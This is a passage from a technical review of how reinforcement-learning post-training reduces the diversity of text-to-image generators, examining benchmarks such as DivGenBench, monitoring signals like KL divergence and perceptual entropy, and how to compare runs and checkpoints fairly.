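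Embedding distances are ambiguous in the same way, because they combine differences in colour, pose, setting and everything else the network encodes. *Position* (2025) ran simple sanity checks on fidelity and diversity metrics and found that every metric failed many of them. A score that measures one attribute at a time is easier to check, since anyone can count the different faces or art styles in a set of images.

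## DivGenBench: homogenization across prompts

Per-prompt diversity scores compare images generated from the same prompt, so they can miss homogenization across prompts, such as the same glossy finish, type of face or overexposed light in every image. Suppose we describe each image with two numbers, the first for pose and the second for style. The base model makes (0, 2) and (1, 2) for the prompt "a fisherman" and (0, 6) and (1, 6) for "a judge". After training, every image has style 4, so both prompts give (0, 4) and (1, 4). The two images for each prompt are still 1 apart, so the per-prompt score hasn't changed, but the smallest distance between a fisherman image and a judge image has fallen from 4 to 0.

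Comparing images across prompts would reveal that loss, but not a change that affects every image equally. If training adds the same vector v to every embedding, then

‖(eᵢ + v) − (eⱼ + v)‖ = ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖

for every pair, so all Euclidean distances stay the same, however large v is. (Cosine distance can register a shift like this, but it misses a rotation of the whole embedding in the same way.) To notice such a change, researchers need something other than distances among the new images. One option is a reference set, such as the base model's images. Measured in the embedding where the shift occurs, FID would then rise by ‖v‖², and recall would probably fall. The other option is a detector for the attribute itself, such as average brightness.

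### The four scores

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) uses attribute detectors to measure diversity. It introduces the term "preference mode collapse" for a kind of reward hacking in which a generator converges on a narrow range of high-scoring images, such as images that all share one style or are all overexposed. Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward model's preferences, which training pushes the generator to satisfy whatever the prompt. They say that Flow-GRPO's KL penalty counters the loss of diversity, but note that "a quantitative evaluation of diversity is notably absent" from that work.

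DivGenBench has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety. Templates combine a basic subject with keywords, as in the prompt for a silver fire hydrant by a sidewalk, painted in the Rococo style.

| Part | What the prompts vary | What extracts the features | Score | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 3 ages, 6 ethnicities, 2 genders, 40 physical features | ArcFace, a face recognition network | Identity Divergence Score (IDS) | lower |
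| Style | 27 art styles from WikiArt | CSD, a network for comparing styles | Artistic Style Coverage (ASC) | higher |
| Layout | 80 kinds of object, in groups of two to five | Grounding DINO, an object detector | Spatial Dispersion Index (SDI) | higher |
| Tone | 18 keywords for saturation, contrast and brightness | pixel statistics | Photographic Variance Score (PVS) | higher |

IDS is the average cosine similarity between the ArcFace embeddings of all pairs of generated faces:

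IDS = mean over i < j of (vᵢ·vⱼ / (|vᵢ||vⱼ|)).

IDS measures similarity, despite its name, so a lower score is better. It uses ArcFace, which was built to tell people apart, and so addresses the doubt about whether DreamSim is sensitive to the identity of the person in a picture.

ASC uses real paintings as a reference. For each generated picture, Chen and colleagues find the nearest painting in a large WikiArt collection and count how many different paintings turn up. From that count they estimate what share of the collection would turn up if the generator made pictures without end. They do the same with a second set of real paintings in place of the generated ones, and divide:

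ASC = estimated share for generated pictures / estimated share for real paintings.

The division follows *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (2024), which found that matching images with a feature extractor underestimates the diversity of even real images, an effect it called the measurement gap.

For SDI, Grounding DINO draws a box around each object. An algorithm pairs up the boxes of two images so that they overlap as much as possible, and the layout similarity is

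sum of the overlaps / larger number of boxes,

where the overlap of two boxes is their shared area divided by the total area they cover. SDI is 1 minus the average similarity over pairs of images for the same prompt, averaged over prompts. It is therefore a per-prompt score, and it wouldn't register a generator that reuses the same set of varied layouts for every prompt.

Some mistakes also raise SDI. If two pictures of three boats have identical layouts, their similarity is 1 and they add nothing to SDI. If one has a fourth boat by mistake, the similarity drops to 3/4 and the pair contributes 0.25.

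PVS reduces each image to its average saturation, average brightness and contrast, and adds up the standard deviations over all images:

PVS = sd(saturation) + sd(brightness) + sd(contrast).

Because PVS uses standard deviation, it would stay the same if training made every picture 0.1 brighter without pushing any pixels to maximum brightness, even though overexposure is one of the problems that prompted the benchmark. The score does fall when prompts for dim light stop producing dark pictures. Reporting average brightness alongside PVS would cover both cases.

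### What happened to FLUX.1-dev

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with several methods, first on HPSv2.1 alone and then on HPSv2.1 and CLIP together. The methods included their own, D²-Align, and SRPO, an earlier method that shares part of D²-Align's training procedure.

| Model | HPSv2.1 | IDS (lower is better) | ASC | SDI | PVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before training | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
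| **Trained on HPSv2.1** | | | | | |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| **Trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP** | | | | | |
| DanceGRPO | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
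| SRPO | 0.310 | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |
| D²-Align | 0.314 | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 |

The Flow-GRPO model trained only on HPSv2.1 loses three-quarters of the base model's style coverage and 59% of its tonal spread. Several quality scores do not reflect this loss. ImageReward rises from 1.670 to 1.703, and DeQA falls only from 4.456 to 4.432. But CLIPScore falls from 0.315 to 0.283 and GenEval from 0.663 to 0.517, so the model also follows prompts less well. Because the benchmark requests variety by keyword, weaker prompt following alone would reduce the variety of the images.

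The rise in IDS, from 0.280 to 0.391, is more serious than it looks. The age, ethnicity and gender keywords define 36 types of person. Imagine a generator with a single face for each type, and let faces of different types have an average similarity of 0.25. If each type appears equally often among 800 portraits, only about 2.7% of pairs show the same type, and

IDS ≈ 0.973 × 0.25 + 0.027 × 1 ≈ 0.27.

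A generator with only 36 faces could therefore score slightly better than FLUX.1-dev. Repeating faces within each type can add only about 0.02 to IDS in this example, but Flow-GRPO's score rose by 0.11. People of different ages, ethnicities and genders must have come to look more alike, a kind of homogenization that per-prompt scores don't detect.

Adding CLIP to the reward restored much of Flow-GRPO's variety. A plausible reason is that CLIP rewards agreement with the prompt, and these prompts specify a style or tone. Flow-GRPO's CLIPScore also recovered, to 0.317. DanceGRPO fits this explanation less well, since its CLIPScore fell from 0.293 to 0.286 when CLIP was added, even though three of its four diversity scores improved. Both models also had a lower HPSv2.1 score with CLIP in the reward, so weaker optimization of that score may explain part of the recovery in diversity.

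Chen and colleagues took Flow-GRPO's settings from a stable PickScore configuration but don't report the strength of any KL penalty. The DRIFT results showed that this strength can determine how much variety remains.

### How much the correction contributes

D²-Align first freezes the generator and learns a vector that shifts the reward model's embedding of each prompt so that the generator's existing images score as highly as possible. It then freezes the vector and trains the generator on this shifted score to try to remove HPSv2.1's bias toward smooth, glossy images.

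D²-Align has the best IDS, ASC, SDI and PVS of the trained models under both reward settings, and beats the base model on all four. However, its generator trained for only 20 steps, while DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained for 300. D²-Align learns faster per step because it uses the reward model's gradients directly, but its final HPSv2.1 score is still lower than theirs. With the combined reward, its score is barely above the base model's (0.314 against 0.310). This is partly intentional, since D²-Align doesn't maximize the ordinary HPSv2.1. Still, the table doesn't show how much variety the GRPO models would have kept if they had stopped at the same score.

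SRPO also trained for 20 steps, and after training on HPSv2.1 it too beats the base model on three of the four scores. D²-Align's advantage over the GRPO methods may therefore come partly from the training procedure it shares with SRPO.

Chen and colleagues isolated the correction better by putting the learned vector into DanceGRPO and leaving the rest of its training unchanged. IDS improved from 0.348 to 0.278, ASC from 0.130 to 0.205, SDI from 0.488 to 0.604 and PVS from 0.259 to 0.437. HPSv2.1 dropped from 0.361 to 0.319, so this model also made less progress on the original reward. But a run that had only learned less should score between the base model and ordinary DanceGRPO, and this one scored better than the base model on all four measures, though only slightly on IDS.

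### Votes on variety

In a human evaluation, 20 people compared five models on 80 sets of images, with 20 sets for each part of the benchmark. They chose the model that best reflected the requested diversity and avoided repetitive images. They judged variety directly, unlike the voters in the GDRO study. They could also choose the base model, which was not an option for voters in the GRPO-Guard study.

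D²-Align received 37.3% of the votes for style, SRPO about 23%, FLUX.1-dev 18.2% and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. Their ASC scores after training on HPSv2.1 are in the same order. A random ranking of four models would match that order one time in 24, so this is some evidence that ASC measures a difference people can see.

For tone, FLUX.1-dev received 26.7% of votes, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%, so voters noticed the loss. D²-Align led with 33.7%, but its lead over FLUX.1-dev is less than two standard errors even if all 400 votes on tone were independent. The two models' PVS scores are also almost equal.

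The question combined following the instructions with avoiding repetition, though a model could do one without the other. In a separate vote on quality, which used one image per model for each of 100 ordinary prompts, D²-Align was the overall favourite with 48.2%.

### Variety on request and variety by default

DivGenBench hardly tests prompts that leave details open, such as "a woman on a horse", which doesn't specify the woman's age, the lighting or the style. Nearly all of the benchmark's variety comes from keywords in its prompts. A generator could produce images in 27 styles when told to and still default to one glossy style when the prompt doesn't name one.

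In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured these two abilities separately. They wrote 930 prompts that leave an object's attributes open, such as "A table in a living room", and 14,641 that specify one, such as a metal table. A vision-language model then scored how strongly each attribute appeared in the images. By default, the generators mostly drew passenger aircraft and wooden tables, although some could draw military aircraft and glass tables on request.

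Scores for requested attributes and default variety can move in opposite directions. FLUX.1-dev scored higher than an older, smaller model on requested attributes (0.326 against 0.299) but lower on default variety (0.785 against 0.815). Those models differ in many ways, so a test on a single generator is more convincing. When Teotia and colleagues raised one generator's guidance, a setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely, from 2.0 to 7.5, its score for requested attributes rose from 0.261 to 0.315 and its default variety fell from 0.839 to 0.802. Reinforcement learning might have a similar effect. DivGenBench scores would then improve while users who write short prompts saw more repetition.

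IDS, ASC and PVS also don't check whether each image matches its own prompt. Swapping the images among the prompts within each part would leave all three scores unchanged. A generator that ignored the requested ages and ethnicities but drew them at random could get an excellent IDS. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate fault, over-diversification, and introduces the similarly named DivBench to measure both too little and too much demographic variety. DivGenBench's scores only indirectly reflect how well images follow their prompts, and checking each image against its keywords separately would make them easier to interpret.

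For prompts that leave choices open, *DefaultShift* (2026) offers a useful design, although it studied generators modified for speed and not reinforcement learning. It compares the attributes in many samples from the modified model with those from a reference model. Individual images stayed plausible, but the colours became concentrated on fewer options. The same comparison would work with the model before reinforcement learning as the reference. Suppose that for the prompt "a car", the base model draws 40% red cars, 30% blue and 30% white, and the trained model draws 80%, 10% and 10%. Half the sum of the absolute differences is

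(0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4,

so at least 40% of the cars would need a different colour to restore the original mix. Because this measure has a reference, it also registers a uniform shift, such as every car turning red.

A classifier can also reveal a shared style that no one specified in advance. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained classifiers on machine-written descriptions of images' style to identify which of four generators had made each image, and found certain words typical of each generator. If a classifier could separate a trained model's images from the base model's in this way, the most predictive words would describe what training had added. They wouldn't show whether variety had fallen, since a generator can acquire a new tint while its compositions stay as varied as before.

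### Pale backgrounds in the released Flow-GRPO models

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, examined the SD3.5-M models that the Flow-GRPO team released. In the GenEval model trained without a KL penalty, every image had the same pale background, and different seeds gave nearly identical compositions. Homogenization across prompts therefore isn't limited to preference rewards. Zhang and Liu judged the background only by eye, but average background brightness would probably have been enough to measure it.

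They also reported a diversity score, which the original paper lacks. For the GenEval model trained with the penalty, they generated eight images for each of 200 prompts and measured the average distance between DINOv2 embeddings. This distance fell by a third, from 0.36 before training to 0.24 after. On prompts about spatial relations, such as a cup to the left of an umbrella, it fell from 0.39 to 0.22, and images with the correct arrangement usually shared one stereotyped layout.

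Some of that loss is harmless. The base model often gets these prompts wrong, and its wrong pictures differ from one another and from the right ones, so correcting them reduces the distance. Comparing only the correct images from each model would separate this effect from real repetition. Still, the result weakens the impression left by GARDO's penalized GenEval run, which kept nearly all of its diversity but reached a task score of only 0.81. The released model scored about 0.94. (The two studies used different embeddings and penalties, so their figures aren't directly comparable.)

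### Independent use

Independent results on DivGenBench are still hard to find. In their March 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues describe it as the first benchmark specifically for preference mode collapse, but a survey doesn't test whether the scores are reliable. The comparison above comes from one team, which wrote the prompts, designed the scores, retrained the competing methods and proposed the winning method. That is common for a new benchmark, and the human votes on style give the ranking some support. The evidence would be much stronger if another team repeated the comparison, reported the KL penalty and compared the models at equal reward.

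*RefMix* (Kim, Simon and colleagues, 2026) would make a good test case for ASC and PVS. For some of its training images, the original generator runs the first, noisiest steps, which largely determine the layout, and the trained model finishes the picture. Kim and colleagues report up to 44% higher diversity, measured with DINO embeddings, at similar reward. Because the trained model still finishes every picture, the layouts could stay varied while the colours and textures became uniform. The two metrics could help show whether this happens.

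## Signals watched during a long run: KL, entropy and reward spread

The diversity scores described so far need extra images from a trained model. During a run, researchers would rather use warning signs that the training program already computes. The average reward can't serve as one, because it often keeps rising while the images get worse. Three other candidates are the policy's entropy, its KL divergence from the base model and the spread of rewards within a group.

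### Why policy entropy stays constant

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. In reinforcement learning for language models, researchers watch the entropy of the next-word probabilities, which falls as a model settles on fewer answers. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that the corresponding entropy can't fall in a flow-matching generator trained with GRPO.

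The network determines only the mean of each generation step. With noise of a preset variance s² on each of the image's d numbers, the entropy of the step is

(d/2)·ln(2πe·s²).

Training changes only the mean of each step, and the mean doesn't appear in the formula for the step's entropy, so training can't change that entropy. The entropy of the whole path from noise to image is the entropy of the starting noise plus the entropies of the steps, so it is constant too.

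The finished images can still converge. Suppose an image is a single number, and generation consists of one step from random noise x₁ with a standard deviation of 1:

x₀ = a·x₁ + 0.1·ε,

where ε is fresh noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. With a = 1, the results have a standard deviation of about 1.0. If training lowers a to 0, every seed gives nearly the same result and the standard deviation is 0.1. The entropy of the step is about −0.88 in both cases.

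Tan and colleagues observed that policy entropy stayed nearly flat during training while the variance of the reward model's image embeddings fell.

### Perceptual entropy

They propose a different signal, perceptual entropy. The program decodes both the noisy result of a step, x, and the step's mean, m, into pictures, and a vision model φ turns each picture into an embedding. Perceptual entropy is the average of

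‖φ(x) − φ(m)‖² / (2s²),

plus a constant that depends only on the noise. For each step, Tan and colleagues estimate the squared distance by averaging over the images in a training group. They use either PickScore's own network or DINO as φ.

Perceptual entropy measures how strongly one step's noise affects the embedding, not how far apart the finished images are, because each noisy result is compared with its own mean and never with another seed's image. In the one-number example, if φ left the number unchanged, perceptual entropy would stay constant even as the images collapsed. It falls only when the vision model responds less to the same amount of noise. That evidently happened in these runs, but the connection with variety was observed and doesn't follow from the definition.

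Tan and colleagues also fit a curve that earlier work had found for language models, with H now the perceptual entropy:

R = −a·exp(H) + b.

Under this formula, reward rises as entropy falls and can't exceed b. The paper plots the fit, but its text doesn't give the values of a and b or a measure of how well the curve fits. Even a close fit within one run would be weak evidence, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can often match two quantities when one rises steadily as the other falls.

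In the wider experiments, variance also fell in the embeddings of Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, in a video generator, and under DDPO, an older training algorithm. These results support the general pattern but don't test whether the formula holds for other rewards and models. For SD3.5-M, the paper reports only GenEval scores (0.97, against 0.95 for Flow-GRPO), with no entropy or diversity figures.

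The main experiments trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore. For diversity, Tan and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts.

| Model | PickScore | ImageReward | DINO distance | Vendi score (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before training | 0.226 | 1.089 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 1.375 | 0.54 | 2.82 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL (β = 0.001) | 0.233 | 1.289 | 0.61 | 3.64 |
| Bonus for policy entropy | 0.240 | 1.362 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
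| Perc-EC, weight 0.05 | 0.240 | 1.446 | 0.66 | 4.10 |
| Perc-EC, weight 0.10 | 0.235 | 1.340 | 0.78 | 6.41 |
| Perc-VC, weight 0.03 | 0.246 | 1.489 | 0.61 | 3.61 |

(Perc-EC adds perceptual entropy to the reward. Perc-VC measures that bonus relative to the step's ordinary log-probability. The rows shown here use PickScore's network as φ.)

The policy entropy bonus preserved no variety, as expected, because policy entropy is constant. Perc-EC with a weight of 0.05 kept most of the base model's variety at nearly the same PickScore as Flow-GRPO. DINO is an independent check here because these runs computed their bonus with PickScore's network.

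Perc-VC ended with both a higher reward and more varied images than Flow-GRPO. Tan and colleagues report that it also kept perceptual entropy higher, so the formula's values of a and b must differ between the two methods. The formula describes how reward rises as variety falls in one kind of run and doesn't set a general limit.

In a user study, 20 people compared sets of images from Perc-EC and Flow-GRPO. Perc-EC won 82% of the judgements on diversity. The two were close on quality, where Perc-EC won 38% of the judgements and Flow-GRPO won 43%.

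### What a small KL value leaves open

For a single generation step at time t, Liu and colleagues give the KL divergence in the Flow-GRPO paper as

KL = (Δt/2) · (σₜ(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σₜ)² · ‖v_trained − v_base‖²,

where Δt is the length of the step and σₜ sets the amount of added noise. It compares what the two networks would do next from the same noisy image. Added up over all steps, it gives the divergence between two distributions of paths. As *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* points out, this is only an upper bound on the divergence between the finished images, since two networks can take different paths to the same distribution of images. A large KL therefore doesn't prove that the images have changed much.

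A small KL can also go with a serious loss of variety. Suppose the base model chooses among 20 equally likely compositions for a prompt, and the trained model always uses one of them but otherwise draws it as before. The divergence between the two distributions of images is

ln 20 ≈ 3.0.

Now suppose that training leaves the compositions alone but shifts each of an image's 60,000 numbers by a hundredth of its standard deviation. If those numbers vary independently and follow bell curves, the divergence is

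60,000 × 0.01² / 2 = 3.0.

Anyone who generated a few images would notice the first change, but nobody would notice the second. Both appear as 0.00005 if the training log shows an average per number instead of the sum.

Another reason not to rely on the KL curve to track diversity in the Flow-GRPO runs is that Liu and colleagues adjusted the penalty until the divergence stayed small and nearly constant. A flat curve therefore shows only that the adjustment worked. Liu and colleagues released a GenEval model trained this way, and Zhang and Liu found that the distance between its images for the same prompt had fallen by a third.

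A rising KL can still be informative after the reward has levelled off. According to McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, only a small part of each Flow-GRPO update raises the reward, and the rest pushes the generator in random directions. Features that the reward ignores, such as style, can then drift, and the side effects accumulate. They report that Flow-GRPO starts to produce artifacts when trained long enough.

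If these random pushes are independent, their combined length grows with the square root of the number of updates. KL roughly measures the square of that length, so it grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates. Once the reward stops improving, any further growth in KL may come mostly from this random drift. A KL penalty limits the growth, so the signal is clearest in runs without one.

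### When tiny score differences drive training

Tan and colleagues also found that the standard deviation of rewards within a group shrinks as Flow-GRPO training goes on. *Pref-GRPO* bases its explanation of late reward hacking on this kind of narrowing. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences, so a group with rewards of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 gets the same advantages as one with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

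Suppose the reward model makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the wide group, whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.22, the errors account for about 0.2% of the variance. In the narrow group, where the standard deviation is 0.011, they account for about 80%. Random errors partly cancel over many groups, but a reward model that consistently scores dark images slightly too high pushes training towards them in every group. This bias has the largest effect when the images no longer differ much in other respects.

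Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 and found that image quality began to collapse around step 160, with severe oversaturation, while the reward kept rising. Under UnifiedReward, images darkened more gradually. HPSv2's scores lie closer together within a group, which could explain the difference, but the two reward models also have different biases, and two runs aren't enough to separate these causes.

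| Training reward | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | UniGenBench | Visible fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.42 | 1.27 | 62.92 | 61.30 | – |
| HPSv2 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 59.31 | 58.77 | oversaturated |
| UnifiedReward | 22.88 | 1.38 | 67.28 | 63.62 | unnaturally dark |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward | 22.91 | 1.39 | 68.13 | 64.32 | much less dark |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 23.02 | 1.44 | 70.53 | 69.46 | neither fault |

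(UniGenBench uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check up to five specific requirements in each of 600 prompts.)

The two preference scores rose in both faulty runs. GenEval and UniGenBench also rose in the dark run but fell in the oversaturated HPSv2 run, so they would have signaled a problem only in that run.

The last two rows show the proposed remedy, which replaces each image's reward with the share of the group's other images that it beats. Wang and colleagues argue that this spreads the rewards out and so prevents the amplification. But GRPO standardizes the win rates too. The four images that scored 0.80 to 0.83 have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their advantages are again about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

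Win rates reduce the influence of outliers. If the scores are 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.90, the highest-scoring image has an advantage of 1.70 under ordinary GRPO and 1.34 with win rates. This could explain why converting UnifiedReward's own scores to win rates made the images less dark, since an extremely dark image could no longer gain much from an extreme score.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* that dividing each score's difference from the group's mean by the group's standard deviation gives a biased estimate of the true advantage, with the most inflation where scores are closest together. Their method divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead and raises the differences to a power above 1, which shrinks small differences relative to large ones. On FLUX.1-dev, trained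 on HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore, it reached 0.67 on GenEval, compared with 0.54 for DanceGRPO. The comparison changes the denominator and the power together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The amplification argument may apply less to Flow-GRPO than the method's published formula suggests. According to *CANDOR* (2026), the Flow-GRPO code divides by the batch-wide standard deviation. In a batch of just the wide and narrow groups from the example, the best image has an advantage of 1.34 in the wide group and 0.07 in the narrow one. Even if every group narrows, average rewards still differ between prompts, so the denominator doesn't shrink to almost nothing. Late hacking in runs with this code therefore needs another explanation, such as a bias that accumulates without amplification.

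Reward spread is still worth watching because it takes almost no computation. But a narrow spread can mean that the images are alike, that they are different and equally good, or that the scorer doesn't measure how they differ. In the OCR task, a group of 24 completely different signs has zero reward spread if every sign is spelled correctly. Adding the average embedding distance within the group would help show whether the images are alike, as long as they start from different noise. In GARDO and *Pref-GRPO*, the images in a group start from the same noise.

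### Equal steps, equal reward or equal distance

Whether a method looks safe also depends on when in training researchers compare it with another. Comparing runs after the same number of steps favours slow methods, because a generator that has hardly changed keeps nearly all its variety.

In Tan and colleagues' results, Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty has a DINO distance of 0.61, compared with 0.54 without one, so the penalty seems to preserve variety. But the penalized model achieved only 41% of the other model's gain in PickScore. If variety fell in proportion to the gain, the unpenalized run would have had a distance of

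0.70 − 0.41 × 0.16 ≈ 0.63

when it reached the same PickScore. By that estimate the penalty protected nothing. The real path between the two points may not be straight, and an intermediate checkpoint from the unpenalized run would settle the matter.

Comparing runs at equal reward, as the GDRO study did, removes this advantage for slow learners. *Distribution-Based Regularization* also compares runs this way, using SD3.5-M on the GenEval and OCR tasks. Its method adds a reward that depends on the distribution of images, and at matched task scores it produced up to 29% more diversity than a KL penalty alone. One variant rewards DreamSim distance directly, and another compares images in the generator's own compressed representation, without a pretrained vision model. The second variant's diversity was 9% higher at a GenEval score of 0.95, which is a smaller gain but better evidence.

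Comparing models at equal reward is fair only if the reward means the same thing for both, and the giant lettering in the GDRO study shows that it may not. Equal scores can also mislead near the maximum, because a run that reached 0.95 on GenEval long ago and kept training may have lost much more variety than one that has just reached that score. Researchers should therefore compare the first checkpoint from each run to reach the target.

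Comparing methods at equal distance from the base model shows how much reward each gains for a given amount of change. It penalizes methods whose changes are large but welcome, such as a new style. If the distance is KL, two models at the same distance can also differ completely in the variety they have lost, as in the earlier example where both were at 3.0.

Plotting diversity against reward over many checkpoints removes the need to choose a single point of comparison. Liu and colleagues include such plots for HPSv2 in the DRIFT study. If one method's curve lies above another's throughout, that method is more diverse at every reward level. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much reward the user wants.

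### Run length and the choice of checkpoint

| Study | Training reward | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (Flow-GRPO) | GenEval, OCR, PickScore | given in GPU hours |
| GRPO-Guard | GenEval; PickScore; OCR | 1,860; 1,020; 480 steps |
| GDRO's runs of Flow-GRPO | GenEval; OCR | 920; 400 steps |
| Hong and colleagues (Janus-Pro) | HPSv2, detector, ORM | about 3,000 steps |
| GARDO | GenEval; OCR | 2,000; 1,400 steps |
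| DivGenBench's runs of Flow-GRPO | HPSv2.1, alone or with CLIP | 300 steps |
| Liu and colleagues (DRIFT) | PickScore, HPSv2 | total not listed |
| McAllister and colleagues | vision-language models, quality scores | up to 1,000 epochs of 4 updates |

These lengths are hard to compare because runs differ in images per step, learning rate and reward. *Pref-GRPO*'s HPSv2 run was collapsing by step 160, while GARDO's OCR run was still at about the base model's HPSv3 score at step 600. Little damage after 300 steps on one reward is therefore weak evidence about what happens after 2,000 steps on another.

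A single checkpoint can hide the trend even within one run. GARDO's OCR model looked better at step 600 than at step 1,400, and the GDRO study's corrected score peaked and then fell. If researchers keep the checkpoint with the highest training reward, they will tend to pick a late one, where hacking is most likely. If they keep the one with the best held-out score, that score will be inflated by chance. For example, if ten equally good checkpoints have measured scores that vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best will score about 0.15 above the true value on average. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another removes this bias.

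Measuring the whole curve would add little computation to training. Eight images for each of 100 prompts at ten checkpoints is 8,000 images. McAllister and colleagues generate 864 images per epoch, or 864,000 in their longest runs, so the measurement would increase the number of images generated in those runs by less than 1%.
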